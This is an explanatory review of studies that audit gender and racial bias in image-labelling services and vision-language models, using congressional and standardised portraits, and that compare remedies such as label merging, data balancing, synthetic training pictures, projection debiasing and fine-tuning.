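In *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems*, Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues (2020) sent official portraits of members of the US Congress to services from Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Because everyone pictured was a legislator, differences in occupation labels couldn't reflect differences in their current jobs. The portraits are also unusually alike. The sitters wear business clothes, look at the camera and fill most of the frame, usually in front of a plain background and sometimes beside a flag.

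Google's service labelled one senator "official", "businessperson" and "spokesperson". It labelled one congresswoman "television presenter", along with "smiling" and "black hair". "Television presenter" was the only occupation it gave to women more often than to men, while men more often got "white collar worker", "spokesperson" and "military officer". After allowing for race, age and party, the researchers estimated these averages per portrait:

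| Type of label from Google | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| Physical traits and body | 5.3 | 1.8 |

Amazon's service labelled men "attorney" and "executive" and women "teen", "girl" and "kid", although the youngest person in the collection was 34. Microsoft's labels for the women included "cake" and "kitchen", although the images showed no food or kitchen.

Labels can be correct and still biased, because a service returns only a few of the many that would fit. Schwemmer and colleagues therefore ask whether a service mentions a feature equally often for women and men when that feature is equally visible in both. Google's service applied the label "hairstyle" to more than half of the women and almost none of the men. By the researchers' count, women were only 1.1 times as likely as men to have visible hair, so baldness can't explain the difference.

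The occupation labels are harder to interpret. Schwemmer and colleagues write that none of the labels is necessarily wrong, and many members of Congress have been in business, but "television presenter" is wrong as a description of a sitting congresswoman's job. Crowd workers hired to check Google's labels mostly agreed with them, but they checked pictures the politicians had posted on Twitter, not the portraits.

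The congresswomen and congressmen had the same job but differed in appearance. None of the women wore a necktie, and none of the men had long hair. Google's service may have assigned the label "white collar worker" because of the tie, and "television presenter" because of make-up or a bright jacket. The effects of these cues can't be separated from the effect of the face in this audit, and outsiders can't inspect Google's training data to look for the cause.

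Google's service also overlooked women more often than men. Its person detector, which at the time distinguished men from women, found 85.8% of the men in the portraits and 75.5% of the women. Women were only about a fifth of that Congress, so the gap has a margin of error of roughly nine points. In 9,250 pictures from Twitter, the service found 45.3% of the men that human coders saw and 25.8% of the women.

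These errors can mislead anyone who uses the labels as data. About 5% of the pictures that congresswomen tweeted were labelled "girl", compared with 1.5% of those that congressmen tweeted. A researcher might conclude that the women posted more pictures of children, when many of the "girls" could have been the congresswomen themselves.

### How the cut-off changes the result

Radford and colleagues repeated the test on CLIP, and *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) discusses the results further. CLIP was not built to return several labels at once, so the researchers kept every label whose probability passed a cut-off. Labels such as "nanny" and "mobster" appeared at a cut-off of 0.5% but not at 4%.

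If CLIP scored all 300 occupations on the researchers' list equally, each would get a share of 0.33%. A cut-off of 0.5% keeps labels that score only slightly above that. At CLIP's usual scale, a label with a share of 0.5% is only about 0.02 lower in cosine similarity than one with 4%. "Nanny" was a weak association, but a system set to return long lists of labels would have shown it to users.

The researchers also gave CLIP a second list, containing all the labels that the Google, Amazon and Microsoft services had returned for the portraits. At the higher cut-off, CLIP attached "executive" and "doctor" to men more often. It attached only four occupations to women more often: "newscaster", "television presenter", "newsreader" and "judge". The first three closely match Google's result, partly because the commercial services had supplied the vocabulary. "Judge" is a high-status occupation, so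 women did not always get lower-status labels.

At the lower cut-off of 0.5%, "executive" and "military person" appeared for both men and women, and the labels most typical of men shifted to clothing, such as "suit" and "tie". An auditor who used only that cut-off would have missed the gap between men and women in the two occupation labels.

An example with invented probabilities shows how this can happen. The table gives some of the labels for two portraits.

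| Label | Woman's portrait | Man's portrait |
|---|---|---|
| Legislator | 30% | 30% |
| Executive | 3% | 5% |
| Television presenter | 5% | 3% |
| Nanny | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Mobster | 0.2% | 0.6% |

At a cut-off of 10%, the model labels both the woman and the man "legislator" and looks unbiased. At 4%, it also labels the woman "television presenter" and the man "executive". At 1%, both get all three labels and the difference disappears. At 0.5%, their labels differ again, with "nanny" for one and "mobster" for the other. The probabilities are the same throughout, so a developer could make this model look biased or fair by changing only the cut-off. An auditor with access to the probabilities should compare them directly, or at least try several cut-offs. Google's service returned confidence scores only between 0.5 and 1, so its auditors could not see which labels scored lower.

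The label list has a similar influence. Radford and colleagues report that adding "child" to CLIP's labels for face photographs cut the share of people aged 10 to 19 placed in crime-related or non-human categories from 29.5% to 14.7%, but the share for people in their twenties fell only from 16.3% to 15.0%. Agarwal and colleagues point out that any developer can invent a category for CLIP and will get some result, so responsibility for the label list falls on many people who have never audited a model.

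Another problem with the congressional test is that CLIP can recognise some famous people. It could pick the right name for a celebrity's photograph from 100 names 59.2% of the time, so it might have labelled some senators "lawmaker" because it had learned who they were. Those labels would be weak evidence of how it labels an unknown woman in a suit.

### Identical grey T-shirts

Kyriakou, Barlas and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Proprietary Image Tagging Algorithms*, removed differences in clothing by using 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database, in which everyone wears the same grey T-shirt and has a neutral pose. In October 2018 they sent the portraits to six services: the three that Schwemmer and colleagues tested, IBM's Watson, and those of two smaller companies, Clarifai and Imagga.

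Nothing in these portraits shows an occupation, so a service should return no occupation tags for them. Google and Microsoft returned none. Google's service gave members of Congress several each, so its occupation labels probably depended heavily on clothes and setting. That makes the necktie a more plausible cause of the congressional result, although the face may also have contributed.

Watson gave at least one occupation tag to 34% of the people, with words such as "scientist", "actor", "orator" and "careerist". Clarifai did so for 7%, using "athlete", "business", "military" and "model". The rates for each group follow from the paper's regression coefficients:

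| Group (number of portraits) | Watson | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women (57) | 30% | 9% |
| Asian men (52) | 31% | 4% |
| Black women (104) | 47% | 14% |
| Black men (93) | 3% | 14% |
| Latina women (56) | 43% | 9% |
| Latino men (52) | 42% | 0% |
| White women (90) | 31% | 4% |
| White men (93) | 47% | 0% |

Watson gave an occupation to 44 of the 93 white men and only three of the 93 Black men. If each portrait is judged separately, the Black men fared best, because Watson rarely guessed their occupations. As a group, however, they were almost the only people it did not label as scientists, actors or officials. Comparing women with men without regard to race would have shown a much smaller difference, because Watson gave occupations to Black women as often as to white men.

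In a study by Kyriakou and colleagues, Clarifai gave occupation tags to 13 of the 93 Black men and none of the 145 white and Latino men, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance. The paper reports no significant relation between these tags and race or gender, probably because the usual significance test for this kind of regression is unreliable when a group has no cases. The paper doesn't show which occupation tags each group received, but the tags in its one example of a Black woman include "athlete".

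Clarifai also gave the tag "intelligence" to 55 people, of whom 53 were men. An audit confined to occupations would have missed this.

In a 2020 study, Barlas and colleagues placed portraits from the same database on gender-stereotyped backgrounds and sent them to five services, to test whether a service would have more trouble inferring the gender of, for example, a woman in a mechanic's garage. Adding a background made three of the services worse at inferring gender. Of the two services that described both the backgrounds and the people's gender, the one whose output was more like human stereotyping was also more accurate about gender. The study measured only gender tags, so it doesn't show whether a garage background would lead a service to label the woman a mechanic.

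### What the companies changed

On 20 February 2020, Google told developers that Cloud Vision would stop labelling people "man" or "woman", according to The Next Web's *Google drops gender labels from image recognition to reduce bias* (2020). The service would return "person" instead. Google explained that "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance", as quoted in VentureBeat's *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API*.

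Removing gender labels prevents the service from misgendering people outright, but a model without the label "woman" can still respond to long hair when it chooses between "television presenter" and "spokesperson". Some occupation labels also specify a gender. VentureBeat notes that systems such as Microsoft's could label people "waitress" or "military woman". Without gender labels, outsiders can no longer repeat the test that found Google's detector overlooking congresswomen, at least not in the same form.

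IBM went further and closed its tagging service at the end of 2021. In August of that year, Barlas, Krahn and colleagues sent the grey T-shirt portraits to the other five services again for *Shifting Our Awareness, Taking Back Tags*. Google no longer returned gender or age tags. Despite its announcement, it tagged none of the 597 people as "person", and its new tags included "mammal".

Occupation and social-role tags had become more common since the first audit. Clarifai no longer tagged these portraits "athlete", "business" or "military", yet the share of people it gave an occupation or social role rose from 7% to 17%. Its remaining tags of this kind were "model", "scholar" and "son", although a portrait does not show family relationships. Imagga gave such tags, including "model" and "cover girl", to 38% of people. The first audit gave no rate for Imagga, so the size of its increase is uncertain.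 Amazon added "performer" but used it for only about 1% of people.

Amazon's gender tags changed much more. The table shows the share of people whose gender its tags identified correctly.

| Audit of Amazon's service | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | 87% | 23% |
| August 2021 | 43% | 82% |

An auditor would have concluded that Amazon's service failed men in 2018 but women in 2021. By then the service had gained a masculine tag, "boy". Barlas and colleagues suggest that the company may have been trying to balance its results, but they stress that repeating an audit can't reveal why the output changed. A tag might also disappear without the company deleting it, because an updated model might score it below the cut-off for these portraits. Barlas and colleagues also found that update notices rarely mention such changes, so a developer who had tested a service carefully in 2018 could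 have been relying on results that no longer held.

### Asking an assistant what someone does for a living

General-purpose assistants can now do much of what these services did, and can also answer questions. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), which describes the safety testing of an early assistant that accepted pictures, gives "what job does she have?" as an example of a request for an ungrounded inference, one that the picture and the user's text don't support. Early versions of the model often produced stereotypes when asked to choose between options and explain the choice. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for ungrounded inferences about people, called this a conservative approach, and hoped to allow more answers in low-risk cases.

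OpenAI reported that the rate of "correct refusal style" for these questions rose from 7.5% to 50%. It counted only short refusals as correct, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model guessed someone's job.

Blind users had reasons to want fewer refusals. From March 2023, OpenAI and Be My Eyes, which makes tools for people with impaired vision, tested a picture-description service based on the model. By September it had 16,000 test users, who requested about 25,000 descriptions a day. Many wanted to know what the people around them looked like, so OpenAI worked on ways to describe faces without naming anyone. Testers also complained that the model sometimes made basic errors with great confidence. OpenAI did not report how often the model got occupations wrong, or whether such errors differed by gender.

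Later assistants have not been consistently cautious. GPT-5 declined about half of the ambiguous PAIRS questions in Hirota and colleagues' test. *Safe-LLaVA* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, correctly refused only 2.4% of one set of questions about people's biometric traits and 8.6% of another. Those questions did not concern jobs, but *Popular AI models use arbitrary facial features to predict criminality* (Dolan, 2026) describes chatbots that also judged competence from faces.

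No one seems to have published a repeat of the congressional test on a current assistant. A repeat would need lesser-known people who share a job, because an assistant that recognises a senator doesn't have to infer the job from the portrait.

Researchers already use AI assistants as labelling services. *Strike a POSE* (2026), a study of gender bias in generated pictures, used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to label the perceived gender and occupation of the people shown. Google had withdrawn the labels "man" and "woman" from Cloud Vision six years earlier. The researchers asked about gender and occupation in separate calls, so the model's answer to one question could not influence its answer to the other. But both calls showed the model the same person, and if it labels men as doctors more readily than women, the study's measure of whether a picture shows the requested occupation will have the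 same bias.

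## Trials of remedies

When Google stopped returning the labels "man" and "woman", it used the simplest kind of remedy, which is to change the list of labels without changing the model. Developers can also change the training data, edit a finished model's vectors, or retrain or re-prompt a model that answers questions. Most of these remedies have reduced bias in at least one test, but some require far more resources than others.

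### Changing the labels

A developer worried about occupation labels could drop roles that rarely appear in pictures, merge similar roles, allow two labels per person or let the model abstain. Each option makes some people harder to find. The earlier example of 1,000 people in scrubs, 800 nurses and 200 doctors, illustrates this loss.

If the developer drops "nurse" from the list of labels, a search for nurses by label returns nobody. If "doctor" stays on the list, the model will label some nurses as doctors, because a softmax always divides 100% among the remaining labels. The developer therefore has to drop similar roles together. Deciding which roles to drop is also hard, since a filter based on imageability would keep "daughter".

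The FACET results of Yasser and colleagues allow a rough trial of merging labels. Adding up the "nurse" and "doctor" labels their CLIP model gave shows how often the model would have been right if both labels had counted as "healthcare worker".

| True occupation | Men, separate labels | Women, separate labels | Men, merged | Women, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 44.9% | 83.1% | 65.0% | 86.2% |
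| Doctor | 37.2% | 13.4% | 76.6% | 91.6% |

Merging the "nurse" and "doctor" labels reduces the recall gap for nurses from 38 points to 21. For doctors, it changes a 24-point gap in favour of men to a 15-point gap in favour of women. Merging removes the confusion between the two jobs, but the model still gives a larger share of men than women a label from outside the pair. A trial with a real "healthcare worker" label could produce different results because that label would have its own text vector.

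In the example, a search for nurses under the merged label would return all 1,000 people, one in five of them a doctor. A search for doctors would return the same people, with four nurses for every doctor. Merging the labels harms search most when the pictures contain good evidence of occupation. With separate labels, the model that reads 90% of badges correctly would return 740 people for "nurse", and 97% of them would be nurses.

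Giving unclear pictures both labels keeps them searchable under either word, while clear pictures keep a single label. It can also hide bias from an auditor. FACET counts either label as correct when annotators gave a person two, so a model that labeled every such woman "nurse" and every such man "doctor" would be scored as correct every time. The auditor would have to check which label the model chose for each group.

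Abstention reduces mistakes but also reduces coverage. If half the badges were legible and the model answered only for those, a search would find 400 of the 800 nurses and no doctors. But models often don't abstain when they should. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) describes a test of 22 open models on 5,000 pictures of adults, from which the researchers tried to remove any that showed a job. They asked whether each person had a certain trait or skill or suited one of 40 occupations, and always offered "unsure" as an option. The LLaVA-1.5 models typically chose it 9% of the time, and even Phi-3.5-Vision, from the most cautious family, chose it only 31% of the time.

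### Balancing the training data

Balancing a training set can target the overall numbers of women and men, or the link between gender and occupation. Suppose a training set has pictures of 80 women and 20 men captioned "nurse", and of 20 women and 80 men captioned "engineer". It has no representation bias, because there are 100 people of each gender, but it has a strong association bias. Dropping 60 of the female nurses and 60 of the male engineers would remove the association, but it would also discard 60% of the pictures.

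Alabdulmohsin and colleagues automated this choice for web data. Their algorithm gives each picture-text pair a weight *q* between 0 and 1, which is its chance of staying in the training set. The weights have to satisfy two conditions:

$$\left|E[q\,(s-\pi)]\right| \le \epsilon_R, \qquad \left|E[q\,(s-\pi)\,y]\right| \le \epsilon_D$$

Here *s* is 1 if the pair shows or mentions a woman, *y* is 1 if the pair involves a given occupation, π is the target share of women, and the tolerances ε are small numbers. The left condition limits representation bias, and the right one limits association bias. In the example, giving each female nurse and each male engineer a weight of 0.25 and everyone else a weight of 1 makes both averages zero. The real data needed a much smaller cut, about 10%.

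In one study, researchers trained more than 150 CLIP models on original data, balanced data, or one followed by the other. To measure representation bias, they had the models choose between "man" and "woman" for 8,000 pictures from ImageNet, a dataset in which few pictures show people. Balancing reduced the models' tendency to choose one gender, and the data used last had the most effect, even when it made up only a tenth of the training. A developer can therefore correct this bias by training a finished model a little longer on balanced data.

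Associations between gender and occupation were harder to remove. They weakened gradually as more of the training used balanced data, and it made little difference whether that data came first or last. The researchers also tried balancing objects that might stand in for gender, such as computers and briefcases. This reduced representation bias but left stronger occupational associations than balancing gender and occupation alone, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy so many conditions at once.

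A larger trial used SigLIP models trained on 10 billion examples, after a filter had removed pictures that matched their texts poorly. For each occupation, the model received a picture of a random man and one of a random woman and chose which of them had the job. The gap is the difference between how often it chose the man and how often it chose the woman.

| Measure | Original data | Balanced data |
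|---|---|---|
| Largest gap for any occupation, FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| Largest gap, UTKFace (also faces) | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| Largest gap, MIAP (everyday scenes) | 28.4 | 20.5 |
| Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| Right caption among the top five, COCO | 86.0% | 87.1% |

The remedy reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. With a gap of 29.9 points, the model still chose one gender about 65% of the time for its worst occupation. Quality did not suffer here, but it did in the CLIP models trained on less carefully filtered data. Balancing had removed many pictures of people, and those models became better at classifying objects but worse at matching photographs with captions, which often involves people.

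### Training on generated pictures

A developer can add pictures of male nurses instead of discarding pictures of female ones. This made the doctor-or-nurse classifier built by Selvaraju and colleagues more accurate, but collecting suitable photographs for hundreds of occupations would be slow. In *They're All Doctors*, Abdel Magid, Wang and colleagues (2024) generated the pictures instead.

A language model wrote about 8,300 captions, such as a chef garnishing a dish, covering roughly 270 occupations. The captions did not mention gender or race. An image generator made three pictures for each caption. Other software masked the hair, face and other visible parts of the body in each picture and repainted them four times to show different people, leaving the clothes, tools and room unchanged. This gave about 100,000 pictures of occupations, and the researchers added a similar number on other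 subjects.

They then trained CLIP further on these pictures. Besides matching pictures with captions, the training pulled the vectors of different people in the same scene closer together. Finally, the researchers averaged the new weights with the original ones:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

With α at 0.5, the result is halfway between the two models. To measure bias, the researchers ranked photographs against a text and calculated the MaxSkew of the top 1,000:

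$$\text{MaxSkew} = \max_g \ln\frac{\text{share of group } g \text{ in the results}}{\text{equal share}}$$

A score of 0 means equal shares. With two genders, 0.26 means one gender has about 65% of the places, and 0.13 means about 57%.

For one CLIP model, the gender score on FairFace fell from 0.26 to 0.13 and the race score from 0.41 to 0.25. The improvement was smaller on PATA, a collection of photographs of people in 20 kinds of scene, where the gender score fell from 0.18 to 0.13 and the race score from 0.46 to 0.39. A second CLIP model also improved on FairFace, but its gender score on PATA stayed at 0.19.

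The researchers also compared how closely occupation names matched PATA's pictures of women and of men. For the 20 most biased occupations, the average difference in cosine similarity fell from 0.0145 to 0.0065. With CLIP's usual scaling factor of 100, the original difference could multiply the odds between two labels by about 4.3, and the reduced difference by about 1.9. All 20 occupations had appeared in the training pictures, so this comparison doesn't show the effect on occupations that hadn't.

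The training lowered ImageNet accuracy from 68% to 61% for the first model and from 63% to 55% for the second, though photo search performance on another collection hardly changed. Abdel Magid and colleagues describe performance on other tasks as similar, which understates a loss of seven or eight points. Smaller values of α, up to about 0.2, slightly improved both fairness and ImageNet accuracy but removed less of the bias. The training also teaches the model to treat clothes and props as defining a job. This is sensible for a chef's jacket, but it could make the model worse at recognising a doctor without a white coat.

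### Removing a gender direction

Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, changed neither the data nor the weights. They edited the text vectors instead, by removing the part that points in a gender direction, as Marin-Llobet and colleagues later did inside Qwen2-VL. To remove several directions at once, they put the vectors of texts such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female" into the columns of a matrix *A* and multiply each text vector by

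$$P = I - A(A^{T}A)^{-1}A^{T}$$

An example with two dimensions and a single gender direction shows how the projection works. The first number in each vector stands for gender, with positive values for female, and the second stands for medical content. "Doctor" leans male at (−0.28, 0.96), and "female doctor" is at (0.6, 0.8). A picture of a female doctor is also at (0.6, 0.8), and a picture of a male doctor is at (−0.6, 0.8). The gender direction is (1, 0), so the projection sets the first number of each text vector to zero. Rescaling the text vectors to length one then puts both at (0, 1).

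| Text | Match with the woman | Match with the man | Match with either, after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Female doctor | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.80 |

As intended, a search for "doctor" no longer ranks the man above the woman. But a search for "female doctor" now ranks them equally, because the projection also removes the effect of the word "female".

*SANER* (Hirota, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured this loss with an image generator that uses CLIP's text vectors. When the prompt specified a woman in some occupation, the original generator always produced a woman, but after projection it did so only 58% of the time. For prompts that specified a man, the rate fell from 100% to 79%.

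Projection can delete the occupation too. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* points out that the vectors for "female doctor" and "male doctor" both contain the meaning "doctor". If "male doctor" is at (−0.6, 0.8) in the example, removing both vectors in full would leave nothing. Removing only their difference, (1.2, 0), leaves the medical part unchanged.

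Gerych, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *BendVLM*, suggest preserving a gender that the user has asked for by leaving the query's vector unedited. Hirota and colleagues instead trained a small extra layer on captions. The layer moves a neutral text, such as "a person is eating salad", until it is equally close to the versions with "woman" and "man", while other training terms keep the original captions' vectors largely intact. With this layer, the generator again produced the requested gender every time, and CLIP's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 65.4% to 65.2%.

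### Retraining and prompting models that answer questions

*Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* tests several remedies on five of its 22 models. It counts a model as biased about an occupation if the model's average probability of answering "yes" differs significantly between pictures of women and men. The remedies that need training use half of the traits, skills and occupations, and the paper tests all the remedies on the other half.

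The table gives averages for the five models. MMBench and MME are general tests of how well a model understands pictures, and the changes are relative to the original scores.

| Remedy | Occupations with a gender gap | MMBench | MME |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | | |
| Written instruction | 41% | −11% | −3% |
| Learned prompt | 15% | −59% | −57% |
| Pruning a tenth of the language model | 33% | −35% | −17% |
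| Full fine-tuning | 29% | −24% | −17% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 38% | −10% | −14% |

The written instructions told the model, for instance, that people should not be judged by their race or gender. The learned prompt, a set of 20 trainable vectors inserted before the question, removed the most bias but badly damaged the models. LoRA trains small additions to the weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

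The researchers recommend fine-tuning as the best compromise. The case for it is weaker for occupations alone, where a written instruction did nearly as well as LoRA and needed no training. LoRA's advantage was much clearer for personality traits and skills. These results are averages, and individual models differed widely. Fine-tuning removed almost all the occupational gaps from InternVL2-8B, originally the most biased of the five models, but increased overall bias in LLaVA-1.5-13B, originally the least biased.

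The training objective was an odd choice for this purpose. It penalised the distance of both "yes" and "no" from 50%:

$$L = |p(\text{yes}) - 0.5| + |p(\text{no}) - 0.5|$$

A model that followed the fine-tuning objective perfectly would never answer "unsure". The researchers chose this objective because the models already seldom gave that answer much probability. In their examples, however, fine-tuning spread the probability more evenly over all three answers, perhaps because the order of the options varied. The measure of success is also the number of significant gaps, not their size, so a gap that shrinks but remains significant counts as no improvement.

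*Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* reports tests of six models given prompts with up to eight worked examples, which showed only men, only women, or equal numbers of both. In the VISOGENDER test with one person per picture, MiniCPM-o 2.6's error rate was originally 27.5 points higher for women than for men. After eight examples of women, the bias reversed and was nearly the same size, with an error rate 27.2 points higher for men.

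Giving a model equal numbers of examples of women and men is safer than giving it an unbalanced set, but it doesn't guarantee an improvement over giving it none. In one captioning test, Phi-3.5-Vision got the gender of women and men wrong almost equally often when it had no examples. Its error rate was 0.75 percentage points higher for women with eight balanced examples, and 1.88 points higher with examples of men only. Choosing examples that resembled the new picture didn't help either, because the pool contained more men and the selection reproduced that imbalance.

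The researchers also replaced the example photographs with pictures generated from the same captions. For three of the four models tested, this generally reduced the gender gap in errors. The models' captions also mentioned gender less often, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only captions that mentioned it. Most of the improvement remained, though the improvement was under one percentage point in every case.

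The gender of the people in the examples had almost no effect on ordinary questions about pictures, whose answers seldom involve gendered words. This is mildly reassuring for occupation labels, but the researchers varied only how many women and men the examples showed. They did not test whether a prompt in which every nurse is a woman makes a model less likely to recognise a man as a nurse.

### Whether the gains last

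A remedy that works on one set of photographs can fail on another. Hirota and colleagues compared plain projection with their own extra layer, using searches for occupations. The table gives MaxSkew multiplied by 100.

| Bias and photographs | Original CLIP | Projection | SANER's extra layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, FairFace | 33.7 | 37.4 | 14.5 |
| Gender, PATA | 18.7 | 13.6 | 9.5 |
| Race, FairFace | 57.4 | 75.3 | 45.7 |
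| Age, FairFace | 121.1 | 112.8 | 112.6 |

Projection reduced gender bias on PATA but increased it on FairFace, so a developer who tested on only one dataset would have been misled about the other. SANER's layer did better than projection in every comparison, though only slightly better on age bias.

The effect also depends on the model. Chuang and colleagues used a refined projection that also makes pairs such as "male doctor" and "female doctor" more alike. In searches for neutral words such as "smart", it cut one CLIP model's gender score from 0.206 to 0.102. A larger CLIP model's gender score fell only from 0.206 to 0.200, although its race score fell from 0.768 to 0.461.

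All of these tests rank photographs against a text, and improvements in ranking may not carry over to labelling people at work. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* compares eight remedies on FACET. Without a remedy, CLIP's recall for women and men differed by an average of 8.9 points per occupation, and by 49.8 points in the worst case. Plain projection left these gaps at 9.0 and 50.2. The smallest gaps achieved by any remedy were 8.1 and 47.3, so none removed even a tenth of the average gap. One possible reason is that women and men in FACET differ in clothing and setting, which a gender edit may not change.

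Reducing one bias can increase another. When Gerych and colleagues removed gender from searches for hair colours on FairFace, the racial mix of the results moved further from that of the collection. Their measure of this distance rose from 0.61 to 0.83 with plain projection, and to 0.84 with their own method, which adds a second step that makes the text equally close to reference pictures of each gender. Used alone, the second step left racial bias about the same, so the projection probably caused the increase. Hair colour varies with race more than most occupations do, so the effect on a search for nurses might be smaller. The fine-tuning trial measured only gender, so it would not have detected such a problem.

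Forced answers are a harder test than descriptions, because a model can describe people neutrally and still associate nurses with women. Fine-tuning towards 50% may make these answers more biased. If it moved the probability of "yes" from 90% to 51% for a man and from 80% to 49% for a woman, the gap would shrink from 10 points to 2, but the one-word answers would change from "yes" for both to "yes" for the man and "no" for the woman. The trial compared probabilities, so it wouldn't show whether this happened.

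*Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding* (2026) tests a remedy that acts while the model is producing an answer. On GenderBias-VL, where the model must choose between two occupations, the remedy reduced the bias score of LLaVA-1.5 from 23.2% to 7.9%. The average reduction across the tested models was 61%. The next best method reduced bias less and lowered accuracy by 7.8%. The detailed results cover only ten of the 486 pairs of occupations in the full test. These ten were probably unusually biased, because the original score is far above the average of 1.6 points that Xiao and colleagues found for a LLaVA-1.5 model across all the pairs.
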